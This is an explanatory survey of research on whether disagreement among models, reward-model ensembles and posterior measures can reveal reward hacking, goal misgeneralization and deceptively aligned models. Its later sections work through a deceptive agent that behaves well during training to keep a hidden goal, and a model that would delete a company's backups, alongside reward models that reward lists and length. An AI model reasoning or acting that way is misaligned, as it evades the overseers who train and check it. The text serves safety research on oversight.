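What matters to an overseer is whether disagreement shrinks faster than the errors it should reveal. Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026), in *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*, measured both in language models. They start from the usual training loss, the average of −log q(y), where q(y) is the probability that the model gave to the token y that actually came next. This loss has two parts:

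L(q) = E + average of KL(p ‖ q)

E is the irreducible loss, which remains because text is partly unpredictable. The second term, the reducible loss, measures how far the model's predictions are from the true probabilities p. For a calibrated model, it equals the information about the next token that is in the preceding text but not in the model's prediction. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues therefore treat it as the model's epistemic uncertainty.

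Now combine S models by averaging their log probabilities for each token y:

log q_pool(y) = (1/S) Σ log q_s(y) − log Z

Z rescales the result so that the probabilities sum to 1. It equals 1 if all the models agree and is smaller otherwise. It follows from this equation that the pool's loss is lower than the models' average loss by exactly −log Z, whichever token comes next. The average of this quantity over many texts is the spread. Anyone can calculate it from the predictions alone, without knowing the right answers. Subtracting E from the models' average loss then gives:

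average loss − E = spread + (pool's loss − E)

The spread is the part of the error that is visible as disagreement. The last term is the part that remains after pooling, which disagreement doesn't show. The table gives an example with two models and two possible tokens, where the first token is certain to come next, so E is 0.

| Probability of the right token (model A, model B) | Average loss | Visible | Invisible |
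|---|---|---|---|
| 95%, 5% | 2.20 bits | 1.20 | 1.00 |
| 80%, 20% | 1.32 bits | 0.32 | 1.00 |
| 20%, 20% | 2.32 bits | 0 | 2.32 |

In the last row, both models make the same mistake. Their loss is the highest in the table, but none of it is visible.

### How the visible share changes with size

Ravanbakhsh and colleagues compared 72 sets of public models on web text from August 2026, which they chose to reduce overlap with the models' training data. In 28 of the sets, the models differed only in their random seeds. Within each model family, the spread fell roughly in proportion to N^(−γ), where N is each model's parameter count.

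| Family | Members of each ensemble | Parameters per model | γ | Visible share, smallest to largest model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia | 6–10 seeds | 14–405 million | 0.138 | 8.1% to 11.7% |
| DataDecide, trained on C4 web text | 3 seeds | 7 million–1.3 billion | 0.162 | 5.3% to 11.8% |
| DataDecide, trained on the Dolma mixture | 3 seeds | 191 million–1.3 billion | 0.152 | 9.5% to 11.6% |
| Delphi | 3 seeds | 447 million–9.7 billion | 0.200 | 9.3% to 14.4% |
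| Qwen2.5 paired with Qwen3 | one model from each generation | 0.5–14.8 billion | 0.118 | – |

Making the models ten times larger reduces the spread between them by 37% if γ = 0.200 and by 24% if γ = 0.118. The part of the error that disagreement doesn't reveal fell faster, by about 53% for each tenfold increase in size in the Delphi family. Larger models therefore disagreed less, but their disagreement made up a growing share of their remaining error.

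These shares depend on E, which nobody knows exactly. The table uses the top of its plausible range, which makes the visible shares look as large as possible. With E at the bottom of the range, the Delphi share would rise only from 7.6% to 8.7%. The choice of E does not affect the spread exponents.

The spread also helped show where the errors were. It fell more slowly on hard-to-predict tokens and could be several times higher on specialised material such as chess games, folk tunes and chemical formulas. At the larger sizes, it ranked texts by the models' estimated error better than a single model's entropy did. These results suggest that overseers can still use disagreement among large models to find difficult inputs, provided the models come from separate training runs.

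But at least 85% of the error was invisible in every ensemble in the table whose members differed only in their seeds, and the figures do not separate two reasons for this. Members share some errors because no model of that size could avoid them, and others because every training run settles on the same wrong pattern, although the network could have learned a better one. Goal misgeneralization is the second kind, since a CoinRun agent can learn to fetch coins.

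All of these measurements concern next-token predictions, so applying them to goals is an inference. Two assistants with different goals might write nearly the same text but differ in one important decision. That difference would hardly change an average over millions of tokens, so neither the spread nor the visible share would show how often separate runs learn different goals.

### What copies lose by sharing their training

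Separate pretraining runs take a lot of compute, so Ravanbakhsh and colleagues tested a method that takes less, called late branching. They trained small models to predict text one byte at a time, made copies partway through, and continued training each copy on the same remaining data in a different order. They made the copies after 1, 5, 25 or 125 of the 200 training bytes per parameter, and compared the copies' final spread with that of models trained separately from the start.

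If b is the amount of training before the split and T is the total, the results approximately follow this law:

share of spread lost = 0.857 × (b/T)^0.445

| Training shared before the split | Spread lost |
|---|---|
| 1% | 11% |
| 10% | 31% |
| 50% | 63% |
| 62.5% | 70% |
| 90% (beyond the measured range) | 82% |

Sharing the first tenth of training already removes nearly a third of the disagreement between models. Sharing the first 62.5% saves about 31% of the compute for a pair of models but removes 70% of their disagreement.

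The law cannot hold to the end of training, because at b/T = 1 it predicts that 86% of the spread is lost, whereas identical models have no spread. If fine-tuning is only a small final part of training, the law probably overstates how much spread would survive. The data are also limited, with only one parent model and one independent comparison model at each size. Encouragingly, the largest model, with 170 million parameters, kept 38% of its spread at the latest split, compared with 25% for a model with 2.7 million.

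Many developers do not even update all the weights when they fine-tune. With low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, they freeze each large weight matrix W and train a small addition to it:

W + BA

A LoRA adapter consists of a tall, narrow matrix B and a short, wide matrix A. For a weight matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, an adapter of rank 8 trains 65,536 numbers instead of about 16.8 million. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues trained pairs of adapters from the latest split, at b/T = 0.625, and found a quarter to half the spread of copies in which all the weights could change. Those full copies keep about 30% of the independent spread, so the LoRA pairs keep roughly 8% to 15%. Even when the rank was raised to half the width of the network, the LoRA pairs had less than half the spread of the full copies.

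Rewarding a copy for disagreeing with its parent multiplied the spread by 2.3 to 2.7, but it also made the individual models' predictions worse on average, which cancelled almost all of the pool's gain from the added disagreement.

How far these losses apply to goals depends on when a model acquires its goal. The copies in this experiment continued training on the task they had already learned during their shared training. Fine-tuning can introduce a choice that pretraining left open, and copies of one model may still resolve it differently. McCoy and colleagues fine-tuned copies of one pretrained BERT model, and the copies differed on sentences with the subject and object swapped but hardly at all on passive ones.

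### Reward models

Reward models provide evidence closer to goals, because the thing they learn is itself an objective. Developers show people two responses to the same prompt and ask which is better. They then train a network to give each response y to a prompt x a score r(x, y), so that

P(people prefer y₂ to y₁) = σ(r(x, y₂) − r(x, y₁))

where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. A language model then learns to produce responses that score highly. If the reward model has learned to value length when people wanted quality, the language model will exploit this, which is known as reward hacking.

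Gleave and Irving (2022), in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, tested whether an ensemble can be used to detect unreliable reward model scores. They fine-tuned copies of a single pretrained model on people's choices between summaries, giving each copy a new random final layer and a different half of the data. Their first test used disagreement between the copies to choose which 4,096 comparisons to train on next, and this worked no better than choosing at random.

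To find out why, they trained one model on all the human choices, treated its predictions as the truth, and trained new ensembles on labels drawn from it. This let them compare each ensemble's disagreement with its actual error. The rank correlation was 0.25 with three members and at most 0.36 with 42, so disagreement explained no more than about 13% of the variation in error. The ensemble's average predictions were still well calibrated, so good calibration did not guarantee useful disagreement.

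Gleave and Irving suspected that the ensemble members were too similar because they shared pretraining, but did not test this. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues tested it in *Helping or Herding?* (2023). They pretrained five language models from scratch at each of three sizes, up to 3 billion parameters. At each size, they changed only the random seed, which also determined the sample of text each model saw. They then fine-tuned each model five times on each task, giving 25 reward models per task and size.

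All 25 reward models were about equally accurate on ordinary test data. But when used to pick the best of 16 responses, two models from different pretraining runs chose differently more than half the time. Reward models also tended to overrate responses picked by another model from the same pretraining run. Training a language model to maximise one reward model's score increased the disagreement further, especially between reward models from different pretraining runs.

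The researchers then averaged the scores of five reward models and used the average to choose among candidate summaries. They used a larger reward model to measure how often the chosen summary beat an ordinary one.

| Reward used to choose the summary | Win rate |
|---|---|
| One reward model | 85.3% |
| Five models with different fine-tuning seeds | 87.3% |
| Five models with different pretraining seeds | 90.0% |

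Varying the pretraining seed gave more than twice the improvement that varying the fine-tuning seed did. The judge was trained on the same human choices as the ensemble, so it could share some of the ensemble's errors. A second judge, a general language model not trained on those choices, found more reward hacking.

### Errors that every reward model shared

Even five separately pretrained models did not prevent reward hacking. Eisenstein and colleagues trained language models with each reward model and with the ensemble, and then looked for changes in the text they wrote:

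- Assistants trained to be helpful started writing lists. About half the responses contained one when the reward came from the ensemble or from any of three of its members.
- Summaries trained for quality doubled in length under the ensemble and copied more of the original text.
- Summaries trained for factual accuracy became shorter and left out numbers.

Eisenstein and colleagues conclude that ensembling failed because every member scored these changes as improvements. They suggest that ensembles estimate uncertainty well for close decisions, but that all the members can make the same extrapolation error when a response is far from the training data.

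The lists are especially relevant to underspecification because the human comparisons gave little sign that people liked them. About 8% of both preferred and rejected responses were lists. An overseer would want the reward models to disagree about lists, but several learned to reward them anyway. The models' preference for longer summaries is less surprising, because people had slightly preferred them and training exaggerated this preference.

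The experiments varied the seeds but kept the network design, the source of pretraining text and the human choices the same. Any of these shared factors could have caused the shared errors, so an ensemble that also varied them might do better. But its disagreement would mean something different, as it would for agents with different early training.

### Which disagreement counts, and what to do with it

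Reward models can also disagree in a way that makes no difference, because the preference formula depends only on the gap between two scores. Adding 2 points to the score of every response to a prompt, for example, changes none of the model's choices. In *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan, 2025), ten reward models fine-tuned from the same small language model, Gemma-2B-IT, often gave the same response very different scores. The same researchers compare the two kinds of variation in *Risk-Aware Alignment Must Incorporate Reward Uncertainty*, where scores range from 1 to 20.

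| Type of prompt | Median variance of the preferred response's score | Median variance of the gap between preferred and rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Chat | 3.81 | 1.38 |
| Difficult chat | 4.53 | 0.24 |
| Safety | 5.14 | 0.85 |
| Reasoning | 4.44 | 0.01 |

On reasoning prompts, the scores typically had a standard deviation of about 2 points, but the gap between the two scores in each pair hardly varied. An overseer who measured only the scores would get alarms even when the models made the same choices. Eisenstein and colleagues avoided this problem by adding a term to the training loss that keeps each pair of scores centred near zero.

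Banerjee and colleagues use the remaining variance during training. Their method lets the language model change its behaviour freely where the reward models agree and penalises changes where they disagree. In a toy problem with three possible actions, this reduced the chance of ending up worse than the starting policy from 39% to 0.15%. The theory assumes that the reward models' estimates vary randomly around the true reward. If all ten models give lists 2 points too many, the variance stays the same, so the method does nothing to discourage lists.

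A similar assumption appears in more recent work by Singha (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking*. The method trains several estimates of future reward and reduces the weight of a reward when those estimates, or the people scoring the behaviour, disagree. It cut reward hacking by up to 93.6% in grid worlds and simulated robot tasks, with simulated people providing the scores. The method assumes that

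expected reward error ≤ f(disagreement among estimates, disagreement among people)

where f rises with both kinds of disagreement. Shared errors can be large when both are zero. The bound could then hold only if f were already large at zero, and in that case agreement would provide no assurance. The method therefore helps with mistakes that cause disagreement, and the experiments do not show how common those are in large language models.

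### Could a Bayesian adapter represent another goal?

In *Position: agentic AI orchestration should be Bayes-consistent*, Papamarkou, Alquier and colleagues (2026) say that a full posterior over a large language model's weights remains out of reach in realistic systems. They propose treating language models as black boxes and applying Bayesian reasoning in a separate controller that decides which model or tool to use. They warn that repeated calls can provide correlated evidence, so a controller that asks five copies of one model should not count the answers as five independent opinions.

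Bayesian adapters are a more modest way to put the uncertainty inside the model. Laplace-LoRA, which Yang and colleagues introduced in 2024, trains one adapter in the ordinary way, then fits a Gaussian around the adapter's weights, leaving the pretrained weights fixed. Sampling from the Gaussian gives many slightly different models with little extra training.

Whether these samples could include a different goal depends on what the pretrained model already represents. Suppose it has one feature for coins and another for the end of a level, and the adapter sets a separate weight for each. This is the earlier linear example, in which the Laplace approximation keeps the full warning.

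Now suppose the adapter can only raise or lower both weights by the same amount. With the same 100 training points and a prior variance of 1 for that amount, the variance is still 0.010 for a coin at the end of a level, but it falls from 0.50 to 0.0025 for a coin on its own. The adapter fits the training data well, but every sample gives equal weight to the coin and the end of the level.

A real adapter has far more freedom than this, and some setting of its weights may well produce the other goal. But Laplace-LoRA fits a Gaussian around one solution, which would reach that setting only if it were nearby and the models in between also fitted the data. If the two goals form separate peaks of the posterior, Laplace-LoRA describes only small variations on whichever goal the first adapter learned. Training several adapters from different seeds could reach more than one peak, although they would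 all keep the same pretrained features. Mühlematter and colleagues reported good diversity from such ensembles in classification, but Ravanbakhsh and colleagues point out that the baseline used for comparison also shared its pretrained network.

Suppose 20% of pretraining runs produce agents that seek the coin and the rest produce agents that go right, regardless of fine-tuning. If an overseer fine-tunes 100 copies of one pretrained model, the chance that none seeks the coin is 80%, the same as for a single copy. With five separate pretraining runs, that chance falls to 33%. If fine-tuning determines the goal instead, the 100 copies would be much more informative than the five runs.

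Nobody has yet measured which case is more common, but Eisenstein and colleagues have released their 15 pretrained models, so a first test would take fairly little compute. Researchers could fine-tune each model many times on data that fit two objectives equally well, then check whether the learned objective varies mainly between pretrained models or between fine-tuned copies of the same model.

Even five pretraining runs may be too expensive for the largest models. But developers might eventually train several models for accuracy alone, since Ravanbakhsh and colleagues predict that a pair of models will outperform one larger model beyond a certain size. For the DataDecide family, they put that size at between 20 billion and 750 billion parameters per member when training compute is equal. The range is wide because E is uncertain. Most of the ensembles they tested still did worse than a single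 larger model.

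## Can the posterior around one network show a change of goal during training?

Ensembles need several training runs, which may cost too much for the largest models. Some researchers instead track the posterior near a single network during training. In one experiment, their measurements jumped when an agent switched from a proxy goal to the intended one, often even on levels where both goals earned full reward. But a jump doesn't show which goal the agent has switched to, and an agent that learns the wrong goal early and keeps it may never cause a jump.

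### Which solution the posterior prefers

Singular learning theory, which Sumio Watanabe developed, describes posteriors for models in which many settings of the weights give the same function. It compares regions of weight space by their free energy, F. For a region around one solution and n training examples,

F ≈ nL + λ log n

Here L is the solution's average training loss, and λ is its local learning coefficient, a measure of complexity. The region with the lower free energy holds more of the posterior. If two regions' free energies differ by d, the lower one holds e^d times as much of the posterior as the other.

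Suppose we move the coin in a few CoinRun training levels. A network that goes right has a loss of 0.02 and a coefficient of 10, while one that seeks the coin has a loss of 0 but is more complex, with a coefficient of 40.

| Training levels | Free energy, "go right" | Free energy, "collect the coin" |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 89.1 | 276.3 |
| 10,000 | 292.1 | 368.4 |
| 14,000 | 375.5 | 381.9 |
| 15,000 | 396.2 | 384.6 |
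| 100,000 | 2,115.1 | 460.5 |

The posterior favours going right by about 600 to 1 at 14,000 levels, but favours the coin by about 100,000 to 1 at 15,000. The approximation leaves out smaller terms, including the effect of the prior, which can move the switch or remove it.

*Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition* (Chen, Lau and colleagues, 2023) tested the theory on a network small enough to sample thoroughly. The network represents six features in two dimensions, and its best solutions place the features at the corners of a polygon. A pentagon has a coefficient of 7 and a loss of 0.069, while a hexagon has a coefficient of 8.5 and a loss of 0.048. The theory predicted that the posterior would move from pentagons to hexagons at about 600 training examples, and the samples moved between 600 and 700.

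If no training level separates the two goals, both losses are 0 and only the complexity term affects the odds. With coefficients of 10 and 12, going from 1,000 levels to 100,000 multiplies the odds in favour of the simpler solution by 10,000. The earlier result that ambiguous data leave the odds between two functions unchanged still holds, but a region also contains networks that almost fit the data. More data rule these out, and the region around the more complex solution shrinks faster. So if the proxy is simpler, training on additional ambiguous levels could make coin-seekers even rarer among posterior samples.

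### Measuring the coefficient

*The Local Learning Coefficient* (Lau, Furman and colleagues, 2023) defines λ by how quickly the volume of low-loss weights around a solution shrinks as the loss limit is lowered. The volume of nearby weights whose loss exceeds the solution's by at most ε is roughly proportional to ε^λ. If the data determine all d parameters of an ordinary statistical model, λ is d/2. It is smaller when the weights can move in some directions without raising the loss.

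In the linear example, where the coin and the end of the level always appear together, the loss depends only on w₁ + w₂. The low-loss weights form a strip, and cutting the allowed excess loss to a quarter halves the strip's width, so λ is 1/2. Levels that separated the two features would determine both weights and raise λ to 1. But λ is 1/2 everywhere along the strip, including at the coin-seeker's weights (1, 0) and the proxy's (0, 1), so it cannot be used to distinguish the two goals in this example.

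For a real network, researchers estimate λ by starting at the trained weights w* and sampling nearby, usually with a form of Langevin dynamics, from

p(w) ∝ exp(−nβL(w) − (k/2)‖w − w*‖²)

The first term favours low loss, with β setting how strongly. The second is a tether of strength k that keeps the samples near w*. The estimate is then

λ ≈ nβ × (average loss of the samples − loss at w*)

If nβ is 1,000 and the samples' average loss is 0.03 higher than the trained network's, the estimate is 30. Lau and colleagues obtained accurate estimates for deep linear networks with up to 100 million weights, where the exact values are known. Nobody knows the true value for ResNet18, an ordinary image classifier, so they recommend using the estimates only to compare similar models.

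Because of the tether, the estimate describes only one solution and the weights near it. If the trained network goes right, the samples will not reach networks that seek the coin, so the estimate would be the same whether coin-seekers had half the posterior probability or a millionth of it. The free-energy formula can compare the two goals only if someone already has a network of each kind.

### A mouse that changes its goal

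*Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues, 2026) extends the theory to agents by replacing the loss with regret. They prove that the free-energy formula holds for the best policies under certain conditions, for example when the agent's actions have predictable results. For policies that are only better than their neighbours, such as one that heads for the wrong place, the proof needs a further condition that someone has to check.

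Their experiment used a simplified version of Abdel Sadek and colleagues' cheese game. A mouse moves around an open 11-by-11 grid and earns up to 1 point for reaching the cheese, with less the longer it takes. In the main runs, the researchers put the cheese in the top-left corner in 40% of levels and on a random square in the rest. The game has only 14,520 states, so they could calculate regret exactly.

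They trained 25 agents with different seeds, and 23 of them went through all three of these policies in turn:

| Policy | Mean coefficient | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Move up or left at random, wherever the cheese is | 28 | 6 |
| Go to the top-left corner, through the cheese if it is on the way | 126 | 47 |
| Take a shortest path to the cheese | 329 | 85 |

Each policy lasted for a while, then gave way fairly abruptly to the next. Regret fell sharply at these points and the coefficient rose sharply. The size of the weights grew steadily throughout, so it could not account for the jumps. The relationship between the coefficient and regret was clearly nonlinear, so the coefficient was not simply regret on another scale.

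The experiment set nβ to 1,000, so a coefficient of 329 means that the sampled policies had 0.329 more regret than the trained one, about a third of the most a mouse can earn. Because the samples played so much worse, the estimate gives some information about how easily the policy breaks, but it may be far from the exact coefficient, which concerns very small increases in regret.

Elliott and colleagues point out that if training had stopped while the mouse was following the second policy, it would have gone to the corner, although its designers wanted it to find cheese. They suggest that goal misgeneralization may be a case where the posterior favors a simpler policy until enough data arrive. If so, a long plateau in regret would be poor evidence that an agent has settled on its final goal.

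### When both goals earn full reward

In those measurements, regret already revealed every change of policy, so an overseer would hardly need the coefficient. A further test came closer to the warning overseers want. The researchers re-estimated the coefficients of agents trained on mixed levels, this time using only levels with the cheese in the corner. The corner-seeking mouse and the cheese-seeking mouse both have zero regret on these levels, so reward cannot show when one turns into the other.

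The change of goal was still often visible as a spike in the coefficient or a sudden change in its slope. Disagreement between agents depends on finding levels where the two goals lead to different actions, so it is encouraging that the estimate responded to the change without them.

However, the estimates varied much more than before, both within each policy and between seeds. Elliott and colleagues think better sampler settings might help, but they did not pursue this. They describe the change as "frequently visible" but give no rate of detections or false alarms. They also already knew when each change had happened from comparing the policies on every cheese position, and it is easier to recognise a spike beside a known change than to decide whether an unexplained spike matters.

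The agents had also trained on levels with the cheese elsewhere, and training on those levels favored a change in behavior. If the cheese is in the corner in every training level, the mouse learns to go to the corner and nothing in training discourages this. An overseer who had the mixed levels could watch where the mouse went, without needing the posterior.

Research on grokking supports the idea that the coefficient can reveal changes that don't show in training performance. Grokking occurs when a network first memorises its training data and much later learns a rule that works on new data. Cullen, Estan-Ruiz and colleagues (2026), in *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory*, trained small networks to add numbers modulo a prime, using 100 random seeds. Accuracy on new data began to rise sharply long after training accuracy had levelled off. As this happened,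 the coefficient, which they estimated from the training data alone, rose to a peak and then fell.

The average curvature of the loss, a simpler measure, also peaked before the networks generalised, though it rose again afterwards while the coefficient kept falling. An overseer should therefore check whether tracking the coefficient gives any warning that tracking curvature would not.

### Other ways to use the same samples

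A susceptibility measures how a small change in the training data would affect the networks near the trained one. *Structural Inference*, which introduced the method for language models, relates it to the rate at which the local learning coefficient changes. Hitchcock, Delaney and colleagues (2026), in *Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data*, give the approximation

susceptibility ≈ −Cov(φ(w), ∂L/∂h)

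where h controls the mix of training data and φ is a property of the network, such as its loss on a particular kind of input. The covariance is across the sampled networks, so nobody has to retrain anything. In a network that predicted the motion of colliding particles, the susceptibility changed sign at about the time the network learned to handle collisions.

For CoinRun, h could be the share of levels with a moved coin. A susceptibility might then measure how strongly such levels would affect the agent at each stage of training. But the overseer would have to think of moving the coin and supply the correct reward for those levels.

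The loss kernel compares inputs instead. Adam, Furman and Hoogland (2025), in *The Loss Kernel*, define it as

K(z, z′) = Cov(ℓ(z; w), ℓ(z′; w))

where ℓ(z; w) is the loss of a sampled network w on input z. If the same changes to the weights damage the network's answers to two inputs, the inputs probably depend on the same parts of the network. In a network that had learned both addition and division modulo 97, the kernel separated the two kinds of problem, with covariances near zero between them.

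An overseer could use the kernel to look for levels that an agent handles unusually. But finding a separate group of levels would not reveal a goal, since an agent might use different parts of its network for jumping and running while pursuing the same goal in both. Adam and colleagues also say they want to interpret the particular solution that training found, although other regions of low loss may exist.

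### How much would a jump tell an overseer?

A rise or fall in the coefficient does not show whether the network has changed for the better. The coefficient rose when the mouse took up the intended goal, but fell when the networks in the grokking study found the general rule. It can also change while the policy stays almost the same, as happened after the mouse had learned to find the cheese, when its coefficient gradually declined.

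The coefficient can also change without a change of goal. It changed when the particle network gained a new ability, and it might change when a CoinRun agent learns to jump over a new obstacle.

Values from one training run may be a poor guide to another. In the cheese game, a coefficient of 220 would be two standard deviations above the mean for corner-seeking mice and 1.3 below the mean for cheese-seeking ones, so it could belong to either. Truong (2026), in *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence*, found a similar problem with 15 other internal measurements. Within a run, they helped predict how a network would respond to a change in its training. When Truong used them to match networks from different runs, they seemed to give a 16.1% improvement, but 30% of placebo tests did at least as well. The study did not test the local learning coefficient,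 but its results are a reason to check that an alarm threshold set using earlier runs transfers to new ones before relying on it.

The sampler's settings also matter. Elliott and colleagues warn that with a weak tether, the sampler may improve the agent instead of exploring around it, or drift to policies that play no better than a generic one. If the tether is too strong, noise can hide the difference in regret. *From Global to Local* (2025) reports that standard Langevin sampling can produce plausible but inaccurate estimates without obvious warning signs, while a version that adapts its step sizes fails visibly when the steps are too large. Elliott and colleagues used an adaptive version. *Noise-Debiased Thermodynamic Variance for Local Learning Coefficient Probes* (2026) adds that the tether determines the scale being measured, so an overseer should look for changes that appear at several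 tether strengths.

Such checks would multiply an already large amount of computation. Each estimate in the cheese game used five chains of 6,000 steps with 4,800 levels per step, or 144 million levels in total.

Another limitation is that the free-energy formula describes how a posterior changes as data accumulate, whereas ordinary training by gradient descent moves one network step by step. Chen and colleagues saw their posterior samples switch from pentagon to hexagon, but did not see gradient descent make the same switch. They propose that sudden changes in training correspond to switches in the posterior, but not that every switch in the posterior will occur in training. Elliott and colleagues also treat the link between the posterior and training as an open problem. An overseer therefore cannot use the formula to predict when, or whether, an agent will change its goal.

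Even so, overseers could use a jump to choose which moments in training to examine. They could save snapshots of the network before and after each jump, run both on varied levels and compare where they end up. Snapshots from one run usually behave alike, but in the cheese game, snapshots from either side of the last jump would end up in different places whenever the cheese was not on a shortest path from the mouse to the corner. None of these studies tested the method as a way to warn overseers.

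A useful first test would start with a mouse that already seeks cheese and continue its training with the cheese always in the corner. If corner-seeking is simpler than cheese-seeking, the theory suggests that the posterior will increasingly favour it, even though both goals earn the same reward. The mouse might then lose the intended goal while its training score stayed perfect. Researchers could check whether the coefficient changed before the mouse began to ignore cheese elsewhere, and how often the coefficient changed in mice that kept seeking cheese.

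## Would disagreement expose a model that hides its goal?

A CoinRun agent that learned to go right reveals its wrong goal as soon as someone moves the coin. A more capable model might recognise when people are training or testing it, and behave as intended for that reason while keeping a different goal for later. Comparing such a model with honest ones on test inputs would probably not expose it, because they would all behave the same way. Comparing the models every time the system is about to act could stop it from acting on its hidden goal, but only if at least one of them is honest.

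### Good behaviour for the wrong reason

A model is deceptively aligned if it pursues the training objective only to protect a different goal of its own. This requires the model to have a goal that concerns what happens after later updates to its weights, to understand roughly what training rewards, and to expect that training will eventually be unable to change it.

A small example shows the incentive. An agent will run five times in a grid. Its designers want it to go to corner A, but its goal is to reach corner B. If it goes to B in either of the first two runs, training changes its goal to A, but after those runs its goal can no longer change. An agent that goes to B in the first run gets there only once, whereas one that goes to A twice and then to B gets there three times. An agent that took these rules into account would therefore behave perfectly in training so that it could reach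 B more often.

More varied training can correct an ordinary proxy goal. In the earlier two-function example, one level with the coin in the middle raised the coin-seeking function's posterior probability from 2% to 67%. But a deceptively aligned agent that recognised this level as training would fetch the coin too. If it recognised every training level, the likelihood ratio between it and an honest agent would be 1 on all of them, however varied they were, and the posterior odds would equal the prior odds.

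This makes deceptive alignment the hardest case for a warning based on disagreement. An exact posterior could be split evenly between honest and deceptive models, and models sampled from it would still agree on every input that the deceptive ones classified as a test.

### A learner that asks when its models disagree

The best positive result uses no test inputs. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2022) studies a learner that imitates a human demonstrator while already doing the real job. At each step, the learner either acts or asks the demonstrator to act. It keeps a posterior over models of the demonstrator and updates it only on actions the demonstrator chose.

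1. The learner ranks the models by posterior probability.
2. It keeps every model whose probability is at least α times the combined probability of that model and all those ranked above it. These models form the top set.
3. For each possible action, it finds the lowest probability that any model in the top set gives that action, and takes the action with that probability.
4. If the models disagree, these lowest probabilities add up to less than 1. The learner uses the remaining probability to ask for help:

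P(ask) = 1 − Σ_a min_{π in top set} π(a)

Suppose the learner manages a company's backups and has two models of the engineer it imitates. One is honest, and the other makes the same predictions until there is a chance to delete the backups.

| Situation | Honest model | Deceptive model | Learner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary day | Run backup 90%, wait 10% | Run backup 90%, wait 10% | Runs backup 90%, waits 10% |
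| Deceptive model partly changes course | Run backup 90%, wait 10% | Run backup 50%, wait 10%, delete 40% | Runs backup 50%, waits 10%, asks 40% |
| Deceptive model changes course completely | Run backup 90%, wait 10% | Delete 100% | Asks 100% |

The learner never deletes the backups, because the honest model gives that action a probability of zero. This holds even if the honest model has only 1% of the posterior and the deceptive one has 99%, as long as α is at most 0.01. If α were 0.02, the honest model would drop out of the top set and the learner would delete the backups.

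A Bayesian average of the same two models would delete the backups 99% of the time. The usual measure of disagreement would be only 0.08 bits, so an alarm set at, say, 0.1 bits would not go off. Taking the minimum instead of the average counts a model in full even when its posterior weight is small.

Asking also provides evidence. In the last row, the engineer does something that the deceptive model gave zero probability, which eliminates that model. If the engineer runs the backup in the middle row, the odds in favour of the honest model rise by a factor of 1.8.

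### What the theorem guarantees

Any number of the learner's models may be deceptive. The central assumption is that the true model of the demonstrator is among them and has a prior probability w above zero. Cohen and colleagues prove that the true model then stays in the top set forever with probability at least

1 − α/w

If w is 0.1% and α is 0.001%, this probability is at least 99%. The proof works because the true model's posterior rarely falls far. On average, the inverse of that posterior never increases as data arrive, so the posterior has at most a 1% chance of ever dropping below a hundredth of its starting value.

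While the true model remains in the top set, the learner's own probability of choosing any action cannot exceed the demonstrator's, so the learner will never choose an action that the demonstrator would never take.

A learner that always asked for help would satisfy this trivially, so a second theorem limits the asking. Summed over all time, the cube of the asking probability has an expected value of at most

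|A| × α⁻³ × (24/w + 12)

where |A| is the number of possible actions. Because the sum is finite, requests must become rarer, though they may never stop completely.

Cohen and colleagues tested the learner on an invented travel agency, where it chose restaurant features for three fussy clients. A client left if the choices clearly stopped matching their tastes. The learner had 531,441 possible models of the demonstrator. Over 20 runs of 32,768 steps each, it asked for help about 487 times per run, and no client left. Only about 12,000 steps per run called for a recommendation, so it asked for help on about 4% of those steps.

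If all the models start with equal probability, the theorem's bound for this example is about 10⁵⁰. The theorem shows that requests will become rarer, but this bound is too large to usefully indicate how soon. Cohen and colleagues do not know whether a better bound is possible.

The assumptions are also hard to meet. Cohen and colleagues recommend setting α a few orders of magnitude below w, but offer no general way to estimate w. They acknowledge that a computer model of a person will never match the person exactly, so the true model may not be in the set. An approximately correct model might be enough, but the theorem does not cover that case. The demonstrator must also be available, and waiting for an answer must be safe.

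### From copying actions to predicting harm

An overseer may care more about preventing disasters than about copying a person. In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) apply the same idea to theories of how the world works. Each theory predicts how likely a proposed action is to cause harm. If one unknown theory is right, a vote among the theories could overrule it, but the highest estimate of harm is always at least as high as that theory's.

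Their main bound uses the same top set:

P(harm | action, true theory) ≤ max_{τ in top set} P(harm | action, τ)

If α is less than δ times the prior probability of the true theory, this holds for every action at every time with probability at least 1 − δ.

Suppose three theories have posterior probabilities of 90%, 9% and 1%, and the chance of harm under them is 0.1%, 1% and 80%, respectively. The weighted average is about 1%, so a safety check that blocks actions above 5% would allow this one. With α at 0.01 or lower, the top set includes the least probable theory, so the bound is 80% and the check blocks the action.

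This caution reduces how much reward the agent earns, an effect Bengio and colleagues measured in a simple game with ten possible actions and 1,024 theories. The game exploded and killed the agent if a reward exceeded a certain threshold. When α was close to 0, the safety check rejected almost every action, so the agent rarely died but earned little. When α was close to 1, the check rejected few actions and the agent often died. In between, it performed much like a check that used the average estimate. The true theory was always among the candidates, so a realistic problem would be harder.

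Bengio and colleagues also discuss two theories that resemble an honest and a deceptive model. One predicts when harm occurs, and the other predicts when someone records harm. While the records are accurate, the two make identical predictions, so their relative odds stay fixed. If the records miss a harm, the odds shift toward the second theory, which is the wrong one. Friedl and colleagues raised the same problem about engineers who miss subtle bugs.

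The top set can still help here because, with a small enough α, it probably contains both theories until the records first fail. If interfering with the records counts as harm under the true theory, the safety check can block the first attempt, before any false record enters the data.

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* uses this kind of reasoning in a larger proposal for a "Scientist AI" that would explain and predict events without pursuing goals. One component would generate theories, another would use them to answer questions, and both would report their uncertainty. The system could estimate the harm from another AI agent's proposed action and block the action if the risk was too high. An agent's hidden goal would then matter less, because the system would check the action's likely effects rather than the agent's reasons for proposing it.

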